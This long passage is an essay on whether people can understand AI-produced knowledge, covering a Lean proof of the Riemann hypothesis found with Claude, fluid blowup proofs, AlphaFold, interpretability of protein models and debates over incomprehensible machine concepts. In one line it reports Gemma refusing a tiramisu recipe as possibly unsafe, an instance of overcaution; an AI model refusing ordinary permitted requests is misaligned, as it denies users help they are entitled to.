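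In the case of the Jacobian conjecture, the public first received a formula without an explanation. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen object to this in *Jacobian Conjecture* and try to explain the formula themselves. They explain which terms appear in it but not the coefficients, although Tao's construction yields both. Fable may well have had a reason for trying this formula, since anyone would have been unlikely to find it by brute force.

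AI systems helped with the explanation afterwards. Tao says he discussed the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations. But when Cook asked Claude, two days after the announcement, whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, it replied that nobody had found a counterexample. This is probably because its training data ended before the announcement, so the mistake is little evidence of how well it explains things.

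Sanderson used to think that explaining AI proofs would become the mathematician's job, but he now suspects that AI systems will be better at it than most people. He argues that people with the most original ideas, such as Einstein and the information theorist Claude Shannon, tend to write very clearly, so the two abilities may go together. Even if that is true of people, it may not be true of machines. A chapter of the same episode is titled "Good writing requires theory of mind that AI still lacks", where theory of mind means a sense of what the reader knows.

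### The results that people haven't read

These cases are also a selected sample. Quanta introduced the quasi-Riemann proof as one that experts had come to understand, "unlike other recent AI proofs". Wood notes that the unit distance result doesn't show how often AI systems have produced incorrect proofs. Daniel Litt says the best results so far have come from running models on whole lists of problems and keeping the solutions.

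Mathematicians' attention is also scarce. If each of OpenAI's 377 results in October had needed nine experts, as the unit distance proof did, they would have required nearly 3,400 reading assignments. Most are presumably less interesting and would never get that many readers. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that about a third came with formal proofs, leaving around 250 without them. According to The Straits Times, some of the papers later needed correction or withdrawal.

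Even a famous result might go unread if its proof were long enough. Victor Wang, who helped check the unit distance proof, thinks the work went smoothly because the argument was only a few pages long, and that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude completed in November, is already testing that willingness. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) offers a short derivation but leaves one of the necessary bounds unproved.

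## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof checked by machine that people cannot yet follow

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859, and it became the most famous open problem in mathematics. It is a claim about where the zeta function is zero, but mathematicians care about it mainly because of what it implies about prime numbers. They have a standard estimate of how many primes there are below any given number. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is 38,263 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a trillion can't be more than about 1.1 million, and for larger numbers this limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number.

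On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and code for the proof assistant Lean, with no paper. The code runs to 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The code also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions.

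Alpöge and Claude worked quickly. The timeline in the note runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result, to 16 November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Alpöge's proof had some immediate benefits. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Those results are now theorems, and people can use them without understanding the proof.

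### Checked within a day

Mathematicians usually take months to check a major proof. Here they needed about a day, partly because they had agreed on what to check. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted four questions to ask of any AI-generated Lean proof only eight days earlier. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them, in effect, as follows:

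1. **Is the formal statement really the Riemann hypothesis?** Yes. It was already in Mathlib, the main Lean library, and experts had vetted it.
2. **Does the code compile?** Yes. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. **Does the code prove that statement, and not something similar?** Yes. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
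4. **Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through?** Almost certainly not. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own proofs that they can't accept a false one, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a log of his checks. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. A checker called nanoda accepted the whole proof that evening, after 28 minutes. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the work separately. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that nanoda checked 1,484,729 declarations and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

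People still had to read the statements of the theorems, which take up about twenty lines. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. Some functions related to the zeta function have zeros with real part 0, and two of the statements exclude those zeros only by using a strict inequality. With "at least 0" instead of "greater than 0", both statements would have been false.

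The Riemann hypothesis is therefore a theorem, and people know this about as reliably as they know anything in mathematics. But the checks don't explain why it is true.

### The argument in outline

People know roughly how the proof works. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the code, divides the proof into one hard estimate and two steps that number theorists understand well.

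The estimate concerns how far a running total over the primes and their powers up to *x* is from its expected value. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to this total, and a zero with real part β adds one that grows like *x*^β. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, all the waves grow like the square root of *x*. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave that grows like *x*^0.6, which would eventually become much larger than the others.

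1. The hard step provides a ceiling. For certain combinations of these totals, and for any small ε, the combination stays below *x*^(½ + 9ε) all the way from some number *Y* to *Y*^(3/2). There are stretches like this as far out as you like.
2. A wave that grew faster would break through the ceiling somewhere in these stretches. Since waves go up as well as down, the proof needs only a ceiling and not a floor. So no zero has a real part above ½.
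3. Zeros come in mirror pairs. A zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6, which step 2 rules out. So no zero has a real part below ½ either.

Alpöge traces the hard step to Sergei Stepanov, who worked on an easier version of the problem, about equations over finite number systems. To show that such an equation can't have too many solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that had a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 12, for example, has at most 12 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a triple zero, there can be at most four solutions.

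Repeated zeros involve derivatives, and it is unclear what differentiating a whole number would mean. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says Claude suggested theta lifts as a substitute. A theta lift is a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift would replace one repeat. For a total over the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million.

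So people can state the plan, but the details, which draw on several large subjects, are much harder to follow. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) writes that, on a first look, the proof seems to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a vast network of links between number theory and symmetry. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

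Alpöge doesn't understand all of the proof himself. He has little mastery of automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, one of the main subjects involved. On the parts where Claude is the expert, he has been paraphrasing a machine-written summary that he warns might make no sense.

### How long is the proof?

Many news reports gave the length of the proof as 250,000 pages, a number that comes from a footnote to Alpöge's announcement. Alpöge wrote that he released only Lean code because posting a huge, unreadable document would be inappropriate, and he added in the footnote that he had amused himself by getting to more than 250,000 pages. The first theorem in Claude's version apparently began with the observation that a number other than ½ must be greater or less than ½.

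Three days later, Alpöge wrote on X that the figure was a "joke". Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him saying "I find big number extremely hilarious" and "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". Imperatrice (2026), in *« C’était une blague »*, reports that Alpöge also said his code was full of rubbish but stood by the proof.

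Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages but doesn't quote Alpöge for that figure. Alpöge hasn't published a written version of any length. The lines of code are a better measure, since anyone can count them.

### Two hundred times shorter in five days

Volunteers started trying to shorten the code almost immediately. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, describes a project called rh-trim, which found that the final argument takes up 6.6 percent of the proof. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, including many established theories that nobody had put into Lean before. Deleting everything the final theorems didn't use shortened the code by only about 8 percent, and the trimmed version never compiled.

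On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic posted a complete rewrite he had made with colleagues and Claude. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000 lines that includes notes to guide the reader. Jay says the compact edition takes an ordinary computer an hour or two to build, while the original took a powerful machine 21 hours. By the next day, Rubinstein had confirmed that the compact edition proves exactly the same theorems as the original.

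The compact edition is about 220 times shorter than the original. It is much shorter even than the 6.6 percent of the original, or about 1.1 million lines, that rh-trim identified as the final argument. So although most of the original's lines were in use, almost all of them were unnecessary because a much shorter proof was possible.

Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but this depends on Alpöge's joking figure of 250,000 pages for the original. Using Landymore's figure instead gives about 300 pages. Given their starting figures, both estimates are probably too low, because a line of compact code is likely to need more explanation than a line of padded code.

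Others have tried to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical language:

- Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. It works out the simplest case in full. But it doesn't prove the main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen hypotheses, none of them proved outright.
- Lausson (2026), in *De 17 millions de lignes de code à 43 pages*, reports on a 43-page account that a Google employee wrote with Gemini. No mathematician had reviewed it by 30 November.

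The Lean checks don't cover either of these texts. A written account can misdescribe the code or skip the key step and still read well.

### How long would it take to read and understand?

Nobody has timed this, so any estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Suppose that:

- a working year has 2,000 hours
- reading a line of Lean takes two seconds, and understanding it takes a minute on average
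- the readers already know the background mathematics
- a team of a hundred divides the lines equally
- if all hundred want to understand the whole proof, each person also learns the others' parts from summaries, which takes a twentieth of the time that the parts themselves would

| | Original (17 million lines) | Readable edition (300,000 lines) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person reads it | 9,400 hours (4.7 years) | 170 hours (1 month) |
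| A hundred people each read a hundredth | 94 hours each | 2 hours each |
| One person understands it | 283,000 hours (142 years) | 5,000 hours (2.5 years) |
| A hundred people each understand a hundredth | 2,800 hours each (1.4 years) | 50 hours each |
| A hundred people each understand the whole | 17,000 hours each (8.4 years) | 300 hours each (2 months) |

At a minute a line, each of Landymore's 60,000 pages would take nearly five hours, which is slow but not absurd for hard mathematics. If the true figure were ten minutes a line, one person would need 25 years for the readable edition. If it were six seconds, the original would take 14 years and the readable edition three months. The estimate also leaves out the time a team would spend writing its summaries.

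By this estimate, Sernau's rewrite, which came five days after the release, cut the time one person would need to understand the proof by about 139 years. Understanding the original line by line would have taken longer than a lifetime, but one person could probably understand the readable edition.

The assumption about background knowledge is the most generous one. The hard estimate uses automorphic forms, Galois representations and Iwasawa theory, and the rest of the proof uses analytic number theory. If an expert in one of these four fields needed three years to learn each of the others, the background would take nine years, far more than the 2.5 years for the proof itself. A team with experts in all four could avoid this delay, but the summaries would then have to make sense to people outside the field, and two months would probably be much too short.

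So the proof's breadth may now be a bigger obstacle than its length. Jones found the same problem among inventors.

### A proof that people can read

A second claimed proof appeared a few hours after Alpöge's announcement. Allard (2026), in *L'humain contre-attaque sur l'hypothèse de Riemann*, reports that Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, released a draft that a young Stanford researcher wrote without AI. The researcher, Alessandro Masullo, had been working on the problem for more than a decade, according to Landymore. The draft is 940 pages long, and Vakil posted it a year earlier than planned.

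Some mathematicians were relieved to see it. One, posting on Mastodon as theHigherGeometer (2026), contrasted a serious attempt of "merely-a-thousand" pages, which had been holding up under review, with "something inscrutable" from an AI company, and implied that they would read the thousand-page attempt.

About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. Torres notes that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo himself says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. The draft isn't currently a proof, though it may contain good ideas and its author may be able to repair it.

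Mathematicians could therefore follow Masullo's draft but not Alpöge's proof, which was the only one of the two they could rely on. The draft is also a reason to be cautious about the guides to Alpöge's proof, which are only days old, because an expert can read a long argument for months without finding the error.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

Mathematicians had already met a result that was hard to read. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem was whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, or "blow up". OpenAI proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, which adds up to 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years without a break.

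Unlike the Riemann release, this one came with a written proof, but that doesn't seem to have helped much. Futurism, which published Landymore's article, ran a headline calling the proof "borderline incomprehensible". Torres also summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who show that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written one. A reader could therefore master the written proof without knowing what the computer had checked, and the computer check would be no evidence that the written proof was right.

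A few days before the announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that solving the problem would make little practical difference, because engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their simulations work. He thought the problem was valuable mainly as a source of new ideas, and he feared that a solution generated mostly by AI could spoil it for that purpose.

But a conversation between two people made some of the mathematics much clearer. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had used a similar mixture of AI and their own work to prove blowup for several other fluid equations, also with a smooth outside force. Tao (2026) says Buckmaster explained the key ideas to him over the phone, which he found "a refreshing change from AI-based communication modalities". The construction starts with a smooth flow and adds a small, rapidly varying ripple in one place. The larger flow amplifies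 the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates. The construction then adds a finer ripple to that one, and so on. The ripples barely affect the larger flows that amplify them, which makes the process easier to control. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, points out that Alpöge and Buckmaster built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

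On 20 November, the same day as the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that a fluid can blow up with no outside force, a stronger result than OpenAI's. They used a computer to construct an approximate flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao says that the paper is technically readable and its strategy broadly clear, but that it still needs work to become a proper, professionally written proof. He ranks a related proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, as easier to digest, and the Riemann proof as the hardest of the three.

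Because of the later work, people can now explain in a few sentences how a fluid might blow up, but that work did less to clarify OpenAI's own proof. Tao's account of the ripples will help readers of that proof only to the extent that OpenAI's agents used the same method, and the November proof takes a different approach.

Buckmaster called September's events "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". De Toffoli and Duede (2026) quote the remark in *After Math*, where they ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics as people say it has solved chess and Go. The comparison with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, works better for who wins than for what people can learn, because Buckmaster could consult another mathematician, such as Tao, and Deep Blue could not.

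### Out of reach in practice, or an unedited draft?

As of early December, nobody understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and there are reasons to expect that to last. The proof may need more background than any one person has. The guides have gaps in the hard estimate, the part people most need explained. Shortening the code hasn't closed those gaps, and the edition that Sernau's team wrote to be easier to read is four times longer than the shortest one. People may also lose interest. They can already use the theorem and its consequences, so a young mathematician might prefer not to spend ten years learning why it is true. Torres reports that Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

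However, Alpöge never presented the code as a finished explanation. He says that he released it before mastering much of the mathematics around it, that most of the code is probably unnecessary, and that he intends to write the argument up properly. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, he predicted that it would be "massively simplified, likely immediately", and it did become much shorter within a week.

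Mathematicians would normally judge such a manuscript the same way. In *This is normal bad work*, a criticism of OpenAI's October papers, Huiberts (2026) argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain what they did, including which steps needed new ideas and which were well known. Alpöge's release doesn't do that. If a human author had submitted 17 million lines with comments in only one file, readers would have blamed the author rather than the limits of the human mind.

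The evidence so far suggests that the proof was an unedited draft, at least in its length. Readers no longer have any reason to open the original 17 million lines. It is much less clear that people will understand the hard estimate, because the rewrite shows only that a computer can check it in fewer steps. Sernau's team also used Claude to help with the rewrite, so the compression may depend on the same kind of machine that produced the proof.

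A complete written proof would be the clearest sign that the draft reading is right, provided specialists could accept each step without relying on Lean. On the estimates above, a well-organized team might produce one within a year or two. If several such teams tried for ten years and failed, the case that the proof is out of reach in practice would be much stronger.

The length of the code will also be informative. If it keeps falling, from 76,000 lines to 20,000 and then 5,000, people are probably finding better ideas. If it stays near 76,000 for years while people and AI systems try to shorten it, there may be no short explanation. Gowers's list of hints would be a better measure. If a specialist could reconstruct the hard estimate from a page of them, the rest would be routine.

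People would also have to be able to apply the ideas to new questions. Alpöge expects the method to prove the extended Riemann hypothesis, which covers a still larger family of functions. Mathematicians would give good evidence of understanding by proving that themselves, and weaker evidence by asking Claude to do it.

There is already a way to test whether people can see where the method fails. In 1936, Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that has the same kind of mirror symmetry as the zeta function but also has zeros off the line. Alpöge's method can't work for their function, so some step of the proof must fail when applied to it. Someone who understood the proof could say which step fails and why.

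## Protein structure prediction and the concepts inside neural networks

Since 2021, biologists have relied on AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. A mathematician who gets stuck on the Riemann proof can still examine its steps, but AlphaFold's output includes no steps or reasons for the predicted shape.

Cells build proteins as chains of amino acids, and each chain folds into a shape that lets it do its job. The sequence determines the shape, but for half a century nobody could reliably predict the shape from the sequence. Since 1994, researchers have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP, where teams predict structures without seeing the laboratory results. AlphaFold 2 won in 2020 with a score of 244.0, against 92.1 for the runner-up, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in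 Vertebrates*. Its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to judge the contest, report in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that AlphaFold 2's models were often essentially indistinguishable from the real structures.

Laboratories had measured about 200,000 protein structures before DeepMind released its database of predicted structures. Predictions now exist for more than 214 million proteins, according to *Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics*.

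### A way around the physics

Physicists understand the forces between atoms well, so in principle a computer could simulate a protein chain as it folds. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain that this is very hard even for moderate-sized proteins, because the simulations take too much computation and the models of the physics aren't accurate enough.

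AlphaFold 2 mostly uses evidence from evolution instead. Suppose two amino acids are far apart on the chain but touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one of them bulkier, a mutation that makes the other smaller may restore the fit. Over millions of years the two positions tend to change together, as *Starting at Go* explains. AlphaFold 2 compares a protein with its relatives in other species and combines these correlations with patterns it learned from measured structures. The correlations are good evidence that two parts touch, but they don't cause the contact.

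Biologists still can't explain how a particular protein chain finds its shape. If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Trying them all at a trillion a second would take far longer than the age of the universe, yet many proteins fold in less than a second, so the chain can't be searching at random. Biologists have a general picture of the chain moving towards states of lower energy, but *When artificial intelligence meets protein research* notes that there is still no comprehensive theory of folding based on physical principles.

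AlphaFold's success has not explained how proteins fold. Researchers ran eight prediction methods, including AlphaFold 2, on 170 proteins and treated each method's intermediate shapes as a guess at the folding pathway. Ninety of the proteins fold in a single step, and 80 pass through intermediate stages. The predicted pathways separated the two groups less well than a simple rule based on chain length.

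AlphaFold also tends to predict one stable shape for proteins that need several to work. For example, *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* reports that AlphaFold predicts the closed form of the enzyme adenylate kinase but not the open form.

AlphaFold is therefore a limited and fallible version of the oracle that Deutsch imagined. People can use its predictions to design a drug, but they still have to find out why the protein folds as it does.

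### Genes and networks

The gene for haemoglobin specifies a chain that folds into a shape suited to carrying oxygen. Nobody ever stated why that sequence works. Variants that folded badly tended to die out, and the surviving gene contains what Deutsch calls non-explanatory knowledge.

Much of the knowledge in protein networks comes from genes. Biohub (2026), a research organization in California, trained a network called ESMC on about 2.8 billion protein sequences by hiding some of the amino acids and adjusting the network to predict them. Biohub argues that evolution tends to preserve proteins that work, so the surviving sequences implicitly encode the physical rules of how proteins function. A second network, ESMFold2, predicts protein structures from ESMC's output. According to Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*, ESMFold2 matches or exceeds AlphaFold 3, released in 2024.

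But the network's knowledge reaches much further than any gene's. Biohub's researchers used ESMFold2 to design new proteins to bind five targets in cancer and immunology. In the laboratory, 36 to 88 percent of the compact designs bound their target, depending on the target, as did 15 to 29 percent of those modelled on antibodies. The successful designs had little similarity to any sequence in public databases, so the network had not simply copied them.

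Deutsch says that the user of a rule of thumb can't tell how far it reaches. This is mostly true of protein networks, whose users discover the limits when predictions fail. But people who know what a method depends on can predict some of its limits. Latent Space's *ESM* notes that AlphaFold 2 tends to do poorly on antibodies because they mutate too fast to leave the record of related sequences it relies on. Someone could predict this weakness without knowing why antibodies fold.

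### Looking for biology inside a network

If a network has learned rules that biologists don't know, biologists might be able to find those rules by examining the network's internal activity. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's activity in simpler terms. One layer of ESMC represents each amino acid in a protein with 2,560 numbers, any of which may reflect several things. The sparse autoencoder describes the same activity using 16,384 features, only 64 of which can be active at a time. Researchers then look at which proteins activate each feature.

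Many features match concepts biologists already knew. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, studied an earlier protein network and found up to 2,548 interpretable features per layer that matched as many as 143 known concepts, such as binding sites. For ESMC, AI agents running on GPT-5 described all 16,384 features. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that 2,984 of them concern places where other molecules attach and 1,431 concern regions with no fixed shape.

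These labels may not be accurate. Biohub's agents described features by matching them to known biology in databases, so a feature unlike anything in those databases might still get a familiar name. A label can also fit a feature only some of the time. Evo 2, a network trained on genomes, has a feature that seemed to detect prophages, viral DNA that has become part of a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA* tested this feature on other genomes and found that it picked out prophages cleanly in some but gave noisy or misplaced signals in others.

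It is harder to find new biology in these networks than to recognize what biologists already know. Gujral, who worked on a similar study of protein networks, told MIT News that people could learn new biology this way "when the models get a lot more powerful".

### A clue about Alzheimer's disease

One team may already have found something new. The company Prima Mente trained a network called Pleiades on human DNA and on methylation, chemical marks on DNA that help control which genes are active. It then used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. In Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, researchers describe how they worked out what the network was relying on:

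1. They tested what information they could read from the network's last layer. It gave a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but said less about where in the genome the fragment came from.
2. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that drove the diagnosis. Nine features did most of the work, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.
3. They built a much simpler classifier that used only fragment lengths. From seven measurements in each of 354 regions of the genome, or 2,478 candidates, they kept the 11 that were most consistently useful.
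4. They tested this classifier on 25 people from a separate study.

Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length. Given a random patient and a random healthy person from the separate study, the new classifier would score the patient higher 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A classifier that used only methylation reached 55 percent. One that combined fragment length, methylation and the types of cell the DNA came from reached 84 percent. It did no better than chance at detecting Parkinson's disease, so it probably isn't just a general test for brain disease.

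The sample was very small, at 25 people, so the difference between fragment length and methylation could be due to chance. Their 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, running from 56 to 95 percent for fragment length and from 29 to 79 percent for methylation. Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected. A larger study could show whether the difference is real, but ruling out an effect of sample collection would also require laboratory work on what changes the fragments.

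Even if the finding holds up, it is a clue rather than an explanation, because nobody has established why Alzheimer's would change the length of DNA fragments. The finding is also easy to state, because people already had the concept of fragment length and cancer researchers were already using it. The network helped by picking fragment length out of an enormous number of possible signals.

### Alien concepts

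The important concept might instead have been one that people lacked. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish the set of concepts a machine uses, *C*_M, from the set people understand, *C*_H. Some concepts are in both sets. Others are only in *C*_M, but people could learn them with effort or a good explanation. Alien concepts are those in *C*_M that affect what the machine does and that people could never grasp.

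Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the conjecture that alien concepts don't matter much. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a machine that holds explanatory knowledge, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Both forms allow people as much time as they need, as well as memory devices and other tools.

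This is close to Deutsch's view, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the connection themselves. They hope for a theory of explanation, similar to the theory of universal computation, under which any mind in a certain class could understand any other mind in that class. They haven't defined these classes and offer no arguments that the conjecture is true. They argue only that research into how neural networks work would face insurmountable obstacles if the weak form were false.

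Ayonrinde and Jaburi disagree with Deutsch about what today's networks contain, though. He would call AlphaFold a tool with no explanations in it, whereas they call networks "proto-explainers" because the internal steps a network takes to reach its answer are an implicit explanation that researchers can extract.

One of the works they cite, by Neel Nanda and colleagues, shows what they have in mind. It took apart a small network that had learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. The network turned each number into an angle and combined the angles using rules such as

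cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

Nobody had given the network this method, and few people would think of adding that way, but anyone who remembers school trigonometry can follow it.

In this case, unlike in some others, the way the network works is also a reason its answers are right. If researchers traced every step by which AlphaFold 2 uses correlated mutations, they would understand why it predicts structures well. They still wouldn't know how a protein chain folds, because the network could get the right shape without representing the process that produces it. So Deutsch can accept that people can explain how networks work and still deny that the networks hold explanations of proteins.

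### What would refute explanatory optimism?

A single concept that mattered to a machine's behaviour and that people could never grasp would refute the strong form. Ten years of failing to grasp it wouldn't show that they never could. A proof might, but only after somebody had defined the classes of mind precisely. That definition would have to be independent of the result, or a defender could dismiss any counterexample by putting the machine in a higher class.

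The weak form is easier to test if "most" has a number attached. Researchers could write down everything they understood about a network, replace the network with a program that followed their description, and measure how much of the network's performance the program recovered. The weak form would look doubtful if the program never recovered more than, say, half of the performance across many networks and years of serious effort, and more plausible if the share kept rising.

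### Yampolskiy's case for incomprehensible machines

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks alien concepts are unavoidable. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argues that an advanced AI could not accurately explain some of its decisions, and that people could not understand some of the accurate explanations it did give.

Yampolskiy gives the example of a network that approves or rejects mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. An applicant would learn nothing useful from a list of all hundred facts and every weight in the network. An explanation that gave only the two most important facts would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed. He concludes that a non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable.

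But an explanation can leave things out without being wrong. The bank could truthfully tell an applicant that the network would have approved the loan if their income had been £5,000 higher. That explanation is short, and the applicant can act on it. The explanation of the seasons likewise leaves out clouds and can't predict next Tuesday's temperature, but it is still accurate. Yampolskiy's requirement of 100 percent accuracy is an argument against explanation only if "accurate" means "complete".

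Yampolskiy also argues that people can never fully understand some possible minds, because a human mind has a finite number of possible states and those minds have far more. By the pigeonhole principle, if you put eleven letters into ten pigeonholes, at least two must share one. Similarly, a person who tried to represent every state of a larger mind with a different state of their own would run out.

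The mathematics is correct, but it concerns keeping track of states. A mechanical counter with a trillion wheels, like the one that records a car's mileage but much longer, has 10 to the power of a trillion states. A brain with 86 billion neurons, each either on or off, has only about 10 to the power of 26 billion. Yet a child can understand how the counter works. When a wheel passes 9, it returns to 0 and moves the next wheel on by one. If the brain turns out to have more states than the counter, we can add more wheels without making the explanation longer.

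Yampolskiy could reply that minds are less regular than counters. In support, he could use his second argument, that most long strings of digits have no shorter description, so some of a machine's decisions may have none either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to expect that many decisions do have a shorter description. A network can handle new examples only if the world has regularities and the network has captured some of them, and those regularities make compression possible. There would be nothing to explain in a network that had only memorized random data, but it would also be useless on new data.

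A network may still depend on millions of small regularities that have no simpler explanation, and people might never work through them all. Deutsch could reply, as he could about the number 7,825, that people aren't missing an explanation because none exists.

Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's theorem that some true mathematical statements are unprovable. If decisions correspond to statements and explanations to proofs, he argues, some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that this correspondence needn't preserve what the decisions mean. Another problem is that a machine reaches a decision through a finite series of steps. A complete record of those steps would show why it made the decision, even if the record were too tedious for anyone to read.

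His practical argument is much better. People can keep about seven items in mind at once, while a machine might keep a trillion. He writes that people will fail "in practice" to comprehend some of a superintelligent machine's explanations, although with infinite time they would be in the same class as the machine. Deutsch could agree with nearly all of this argument, but it fits badly with the claim elsewhere in the paper that some decisions will never be explainable "even in principle".

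### New words for machine concepts

The limit of seven items is less strict than it looks, because people can make each item hold more. A chess player who knows the word "fork" can think of an attack on two pieces at once as a single item. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words of this kind for the concepts machines use. One of their examples is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which they think may have come from a general idea that still has no name.

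They also hope new words will make researchers more careful. If a network has something that resembles the human idea of sentiment, calling it "sentiment" encourages people to assume the two are the same. A new name reminds them that the two may differ. New names would be useful for the features inside ESMC for the same reason.

To test the idea, the researchers added new words to Gemma, a Google language model. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. They adjusted only the numbers for each new word, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers to prompts that contained it.

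Two of the words taught the model human concepts. One helped it write answers of a requested length, and the other stood for variety. When the researchers asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20 percent chance of including a number picked at random. Ten random guesses would have a 69 percent chance. Adding the word for variety to the prompt made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

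A third word conveyed a concept in the other direction, from the machine to people. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers and trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, so that it meant "good" by Gemma's scoring. When they used the word to ask for "extremely" good answers, the results were effusive and averaged 3.8 out of 5 on that scoring. Answers that were "extremely not" good averaged 3.2, and the example they give is a refusal to provide a tiramisu recipe because it might be unsafe. The difference is modest, but people did learn something about how Gemma scores answers by using the word.

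In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) prompted Gemma to explain the new words they had trained it on. For a word trained to produce single-sentence answers, Gemma's synonyms included "lack". To test this odd synonym, they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to ordinary questions, and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With the same phrase, the median length for Gemini, a larger Google model, fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it makes the models answer briefly, although people don't read it as a request for brevity.

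Only the word is strange, though, and the concept is easy to understand once somebody points out that "lack" means "short" to these models.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that people might be able to describe any machine concept in ordinary language, at length. A new word would then save time and memory, but it wouldn't let people understand anything they couldn't before. The word also has to refer to something people can learn to recognize. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles could have given the idea behind the queen sacrifice a name on the first day, but they would still have had to work out which other positions it applied to.
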